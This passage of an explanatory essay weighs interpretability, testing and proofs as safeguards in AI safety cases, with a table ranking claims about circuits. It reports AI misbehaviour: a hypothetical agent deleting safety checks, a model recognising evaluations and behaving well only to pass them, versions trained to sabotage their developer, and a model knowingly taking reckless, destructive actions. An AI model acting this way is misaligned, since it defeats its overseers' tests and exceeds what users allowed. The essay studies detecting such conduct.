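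Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several safeguards. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he no longer expects it to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't expect anything else to do so either. He recommends probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations.

Safeguards work best together when they fail in different cases. Suppose RobotCorp gives its agent 1,000 tasks a day. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 110 deleted safety checks a year. If human reviewers caught 99 per cent of them, about one a year would get through. But that 99 per cent has to hold for the deletions this agent makes, which may be unusually hard to spot. Catching a deletion late also may not help much. Barrett and colleagues considered the delay between detection and response, and the possibility that the code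 is already in robots RobotCorp has shipped.

### Judging interpretability by results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, sets out a more practical approach. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from recognising tests, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They took the steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about what the model was doing.

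In a safety case, this result is a defeater because it shows that the score of zero was misleading. Partial understanding is much better suited to finding defeaters than to ruling them out. A failed necessity test can be useful in the same way, because it reveals another pathway.

The team recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal but can be run on current models. For example, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. The team came to this view partly because it had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. Necessity scores have a similar problem, since nobody knows what score would show that a model is safe to release. If progress were measured on proxy tasks, removing a circuit would be worthwhile only if it solved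 the task better than simpler methods such as prompting.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when researchers pursue both understanding and measurable results, they come to neglect understanding. The DeepMind team similarly recognises that a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Success on a proxy task is therefore good evidence about that task, but a safety case also needs a reason to expect the same result in deployment, which a better understanding of the mechanism could provide.

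### The case for proofs

People who want proofs can point out that examples alone rarely settle what a network will do. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, studied how many labelled examples are needed to be certain that a network matches its target exactly. Some networks are easy to certify this way, but making a network even slightly larger than necessary can make certification exponentially hard. The circuits in the title are networks of simple threshold units, not parts of language models. A proof can use the network's weights as well as examples of its behaviour, and it covers conditional pathways that nobody thought to test.

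Because proofs about language models are still limited, it may be easier to prove properties of the software around the model. RobotCorp could keep its safety checks in files that the agent has no permission to change, and verify the permission system. The agent then couldn't delete the checks by any pathway, known or unknown, though it might still write code that bypassed them.

### Interpretability in Anthropic's release decisions

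Anthropic reports that before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model's internals. Anthropic thought this would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts, but would probably have missed misalignment in contexts the researchers hadn't studied. A conditional pathway could cause misalignment in those unstudied contexts.

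Anthropic also wrote that it didn't understand the model's internal states well enough for a definitive assessment, and compared this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in humans. Its argument therefore also relied on the model's limited capabilities, its training, monitoring and practice audits. In one exercise, a researcher working with an automated agent examined five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is encouraging, but three successes out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 per cent, by the same reasoning as the sampling bound. Anthropic also hadn't explicitly trained those three versions to hide what they were doing.

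Later decisions and risk ratings depended more on capabilities and observed behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after Anthropic disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

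Interpretability helped explain some of Claude Mythos 5's behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. A developer who knows this can consider explanations other than a simple mistake.

### Ranking the claims

The table ranks claims about a circuit from weakest to strongest. The order is approximate, because a good result for one claim doesn't always imply the claim before it.

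| Claim | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This circuit matters on these prompts | A necessity test, with controls for general damage |
| This circuit can produce the behaviour on these prompts | A sufficiency test with varied replacement values, and the same circuit search on a nonsense task |
| Removing the circuit stops the behaviour on every one of these prompts | A separate result for each prompt, using exactly the model that the developer will release |
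| The released model shows the behaviour on no more than a stated share of similar prompts | A fresh random sample from the expected use, and a measure of how many failures the grader misses |
| Determined searches have not made the released model show the behaviour | Attacks by people who know about the edit, tests with signs of test recognition suppressed, and another circuit search after the removal |
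| No input in a stated range makes the released model show the behaviour | A precise definition of the behaviour, and a proof that covers every input in the range |
| No pathway remains | A proof that no combination of the remaining components can produce the behaviour on any input in the range |

Necessity and sufficiency tests, as researchers usually run them, support only the first two claims. The next three need more testing but no new theory, and a developer could investigate all of them before a release. A failed attack supports a claim about how hard people searched, so its value depends on the attackers' skill, time and access to the model.

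A safety guarantee requires proof that no input in the range produces the behaviour, but it doesn't require removing every pathway. Removing v₁ from Hadad and colleagues' XOR network, for example, ruled out the unsafe output but left two other circuits in place. Even a proof that no pathway remained would no longer apply after further training.
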